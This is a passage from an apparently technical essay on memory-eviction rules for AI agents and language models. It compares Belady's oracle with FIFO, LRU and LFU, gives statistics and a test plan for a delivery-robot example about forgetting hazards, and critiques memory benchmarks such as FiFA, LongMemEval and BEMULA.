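An oracle is a rule that uses information no real agent has. The best known is Belady's rule, published in 1966 for computer caches, which evicts the item whose next use is furthest in the future. Suppose a cache has four slots and a program uses A, B, C, D and E in rotation. When E arrives, FIFO evicts A, which the program needs next. It repeats this mistake at every step, so every request is a miss, meaning the item isn't in the cache. Belady's rule evicts D, so the next three requests succeed. From then on, one request in four is a miss.

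Belady's rule gives the fewest possible misses if evictions don't affect later requests. *Fewer Expert Transfers Without Changing Routing* (2026) describes a case that meets this condition. Some language models contain many parts, called experts, and use only a few for each token. A small, fast memory holds some of the experts, but the model uses the same experts whether or not they are in that memory. LRU required 9.6 transfers per token, and Belady's rule required 4.6. An oracle given only the next 16 tokens achieved 96% of this reduction, while a practical rule based on past use achieved 27%.

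An agent's evictions usually do affect its later requests, as Chen and Liu (2026), in *Neural Paging*, point out. They suggest measuring this by running the same task under LRU and FIFO and calculating

β = steps at which the two runs request different records / total steps.

They put β at 0.05 or less for multi-step mathematics and at 0.2 to 0.5 for open-ended conversation, but these are guesses based on the structure of the tasks.

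The oracle can go badly wrong when β isn't zero, as the delivery robot example shows. As long as the robot remembers the near-fall, it stays away from the landing. If it looks up landing records only when it is there, the near-fall record has no future use, so Belady's rule evicts it first. The robot then goes back to the landing, where it needs the record. A proper oracle would have to simulate what the robot would do after each possible eviction.

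Belady's rule also assumes that the program can fetch an evicted item again. Suppose the robot will need record X once tomorrow and record Y every day from next week. The rule evicts Y, because its next use is later. In a cache, the program then has to fetch Y one extra time, but if eviction is permanent, the robot will lack Y every day it needs it. The rule treats all misses as equally bad, so a missing corridor record counts as much as a missing warning.

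The oracle is more informative when the agent can recover what it evicts, as in Liu's experiments. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the agent still had the right page or fetched it, for a set of artificial conversations and a set from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations.

| Conversations | Belady's rule | FIFO | LRU | LFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 87.7 | 73.4 | 68.6 | 65.6 |
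| LoCoMo | 66.0 | 41.7 | 52.8 | 58.1 |

The oracle beat the best practical rule by 14.3 points on one set and 7.9 on the other, so there was room for improvement on both. With DeepSeek-V3.2, a stronger model, the gap on the artificial conversations was only 4.7 points.

The ranking of the practical rules is less certain. Liu explains the reversal by noting that the artificial conversations keep moving to new topics, while people in LoCoMo return to old ones. However, LRU and LFU counted only the pages used by questions or fetches, and the LoCoMo questions all came at the end of the conversation. Until then, the two rules had nothing to count, so they should have evicted the same pages as FIFO. The source of the large difference is therefore unclear. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that on LoCoMo LRU was no better than FIFO and LFU was worse at every memory size, though they stored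 separate items instead of pages.

The pattern of questions can also affect which rule performs best. In one of the tasks by Mehrotra and colleagues, when a few values came up much more often than others, LFU had the requested value in memory 49.3% of the time and LRU 43.8%. When all values were equally likely to come up, neither had an advantage over a fixed policy.

### How many trials a rare event needs

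Suppose an eviction rule lets the robot return to the stairs in a fraction p of trials. The chance of seeing no returns in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 4.9%, so 300 trials without a return rule out only rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. In general, n trials without a return rule out rates above roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 such trials.

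Comparing two rules can take even more testing. If one has a return rate of 1% and the other 2%, the tester needs about 2,300 trials of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only one delivery in 1,000 gives the robot an opportunity to return, each rule needs about 2.3 million deliveries to produce that many trials.

Planting hazards makes it practical to compare two eviction rules. The tester puts a near-fall into every run, waits until the robot's memory is under pressure and then gives the robot an opportunity to return to the same place. The rules' failure rates can differ much more in these trials than in ordinary runs. If one rule fails in 5% of trials and the other in 50%, 20 trials of each give nearly a 90% chance of a statistically significant difference. However, the planted records shouldn't be unusually easy to recognise. If every one carries a large penalty, the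 test can't show whether a rule would keep the record of a near-fall that carried no penalty.

The wait also has to be long enough for the loss to affect behaviour. In the earlier example of the forgetting loop, FIFO evicted the record of the near-fall after five deliveries, but the robot didn't cross the landing again until delivery 18. A test that ended after four deliveries would involve no loss, and one that ended after ten would show the record missing but the robot still behaving safely. Huang and colleagues observe that most recent agent benchmarks use short runs without long-term interaction.

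Repeated runs aren't necessarily independent trials. If 50 runs of an eviction policy reuse the same ten streams of events, and the outcome depends mainly on the stream, the tester has closer to ten independent trials. Ten trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence.

*Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* (2026) uses a statistical test to choose how much to evict from a language model's cache of earlier calculations. The method tries ten settings in a fixed order, from mild to aggressive, and counts how often each one lowers quality too much. It can also fall back on the full cache. A designer could choose the robot's capacity in a similar way, by testing memory sizes from largest to smallest and stopping at the first that fails.

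### A test plan for the delivery robot

This plan is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It uses a simulated building so that the test doesn't require pushing a real robot towards the stairs.

1. Record 60 streams of ten deliveries, with the near-fall as the last step of the tenth. Follow each with 2, 10, 40 or 200 ordinary deliveries by the corridor. Make a copy of every stream without the near-fall.
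2. Train identical copies of the robot on each stream. Let them differ only in their eviction rule: FIFO, random replacement, reservoir sampling, coverage, or FIFO with one slot reserved for a hazard. Test each rule with 300 and 3,000 slots, and add one robot with no memory and one with unlimited memory.
3. Stop all learning. Check whether the near-fall is in memory and what chance of a fall the world model predicts on the landing, where the true figure is 20%. Then open the fire door, request a delivery to the post room and record the robot's route.
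4. For every robot that crosses the landing, return to a saved copy from before the request. Run the restore test with the near-fall, and again with an ordinary corridor record.
5. Put a gate across the stairs, let the robot look through the doorway and request another delivery. If it still avoids the landing, it is too cautious.

This makes 5,760 runs before the restore tests. The streams without a near-fall are essential. The landing is the shorter route, so a robot that has never nearly fallen there should use it. If it takes the corridor anyway, avoiding the landing in the main test isn't evidence that it remembers the near-fall.

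The tester should set the pass mark in advance. For example, a rule might pass at 40 deliveries if none of its 60 robots crosses the landing and its delivery success is within two percentage points of that of the robot with unlimited memory. Having no crossings among 60 robots rules out return rates above about 5%.

The survival formulas predict some of the results. This table shows the chance that the near-fall is still in a 300-slot memory.

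| Deliveries since the near-fall | FIFO | Random replacement | Reservoir sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 67% | 42% |
| 10 | 0% | 14% | 25% |
| 40 | 0% | 0.03% | 10% |
| 200 | 0% | almost 0% | 2.4% |

If the measured survival rates are far from these, the program probably has a bug. Testing at one waiting time isn't enough, because in the table FIFO is the best of the three rules after two deliveries and reservoir sampling is the worst, but after ten the order is reversed.

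### What existing tests can detect

The two-target test that Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues used to study local forgetting is called Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA. Its design comes from neuroscience experiments that tested whether rodents plan with an internal model. The tester regularly pauses training and freezes the network's weights to measure how close the agent's policy is to the best possible one.

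An agent can fail because of outdated records, lost knowledge of distant places or bad planning, so the tester also has to check the model's predictions in each region to find the cause. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues call the test an analytical tool, not a benchmark, because it isolates one ability from others, such as exploration. It doesn't test memory for rare events, since the agent trains from starting points all over the environment before the change. A tester could adapt it by replacing one of the targets with a fall that happens only once.

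*Forgetful but Faithful* presents both a memory system, MaRS, and a benchmark for it, FiFA. The benchmark simulates social gatherings, joint projects and other situations in which agents have to remember people and tasks. It combines six eviction rules, five memory sizes and ten random seeds, for a total of 300 runs, and replays the same events for every rule and size. That is good experimental design, but the results depend heavily on one composite score:

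score = 0.25 × coherence + 0.25 × goals completed + 0.20 × social recall + 0.15 × privacy + 0.15 × cost efficiency.

Random eviction scored highest, at 0.635, although its agents completed only 7.8% of their goals. If they had completed none, it would have scored 0.615, still ahead of second-placed FIFO at 0.602. Social recall was close to perfect for every rule, partly because it counts only the references an agent makes to people. An agent that has forgotten most people can still get a perfect score by rarely mentioning anyone.

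The FiFA paper suggests that giving more weight to goal completion would favour Hybrid, a rule that combines age, importance and summaries. The published averages don't support this, because random eviction beat Hybrid on every measure except privacy, including goal completion. The abstract gives Hybrid a winning score of about 0.911, but the results table gives it 0.589, which matches the scoring formula. The table also leaves out one of the six rules. FiFA may be useful for studying trade-offs between its five measures, but these results are weak evidence for choosing a rule.

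*LongMemEval* and *MemoryAgentBench* are better suited to testing whether an agent has lost ordinary facts. *MemoryAgentBench* gives the agent information in stages and tests four abilities, including how it handles conflicting facts. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* that both benchmarks check whether an agent answers with the latest version of a fact, but not whether the old version is gone. The version of *LongMemEval* used in *BudgetBench* contains mainly the conversations needed for the answers, so it is an easier test of an eviction rule than a full history would be.

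An average over such questions can hide one critical loss. On a test with 500 questions, forgetting the stairs would lower the robot's score by 0.2 percentage points, and remembering two more kitchen deliveries would more than make up for it. In Liu's artificial conversations, the agent had or found the right page for 74% of questions overall, but for 94% of those about allergies and only 52% of those about other medical facts. Reporting each type separately reveals this difference, and a record as important as the near-fall needs its own pass mark.

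BEMULA, an October 2026 benchmark by Xie and colleagues, tests whether systems can forget on request. It contains 50 long dialogues in which users make 135 requests to forget something, such as a home address. Each dialogue has a control version with small talk in place of the requests. A system generally gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it could recall that fact in the control version, so it can't pass by never storing anything. Other questions check whether it has kept unrelated facts, can learn similar new ones and doesn't reveal the deleted fact when someone tries to extract it.

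The best result came from the memory system LangMem, running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It correctly answered 40.6% of the forgetting questions, 74.0% of those about unrelated facts and 89.5% of those about new facts. But only two of 135 requests (1.5%) passed every check. No other system did better, and most had no requests that passed. An all-or-nothing score can exaggerate failure because it falls quickly as the number of questions grows. A system with a 90% chance of getting each of 12 independent questions right would pass all of them only 28% of the time.

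BEMULA shows why a correct answer is weak evidence about what a memory contains, although it doesn't test whether a full memory loses the wrong records. When users replaced an old fact with a new one, every system running on the two stronger models gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time, but no system withheld the old value more than 30.5% of the time when questions were designed to extract it. Similarly, a robot that takes the corridor may still have a world model that predicts level floor beyond the fire door, and only a test with the corridor blocked would reveal the problem.
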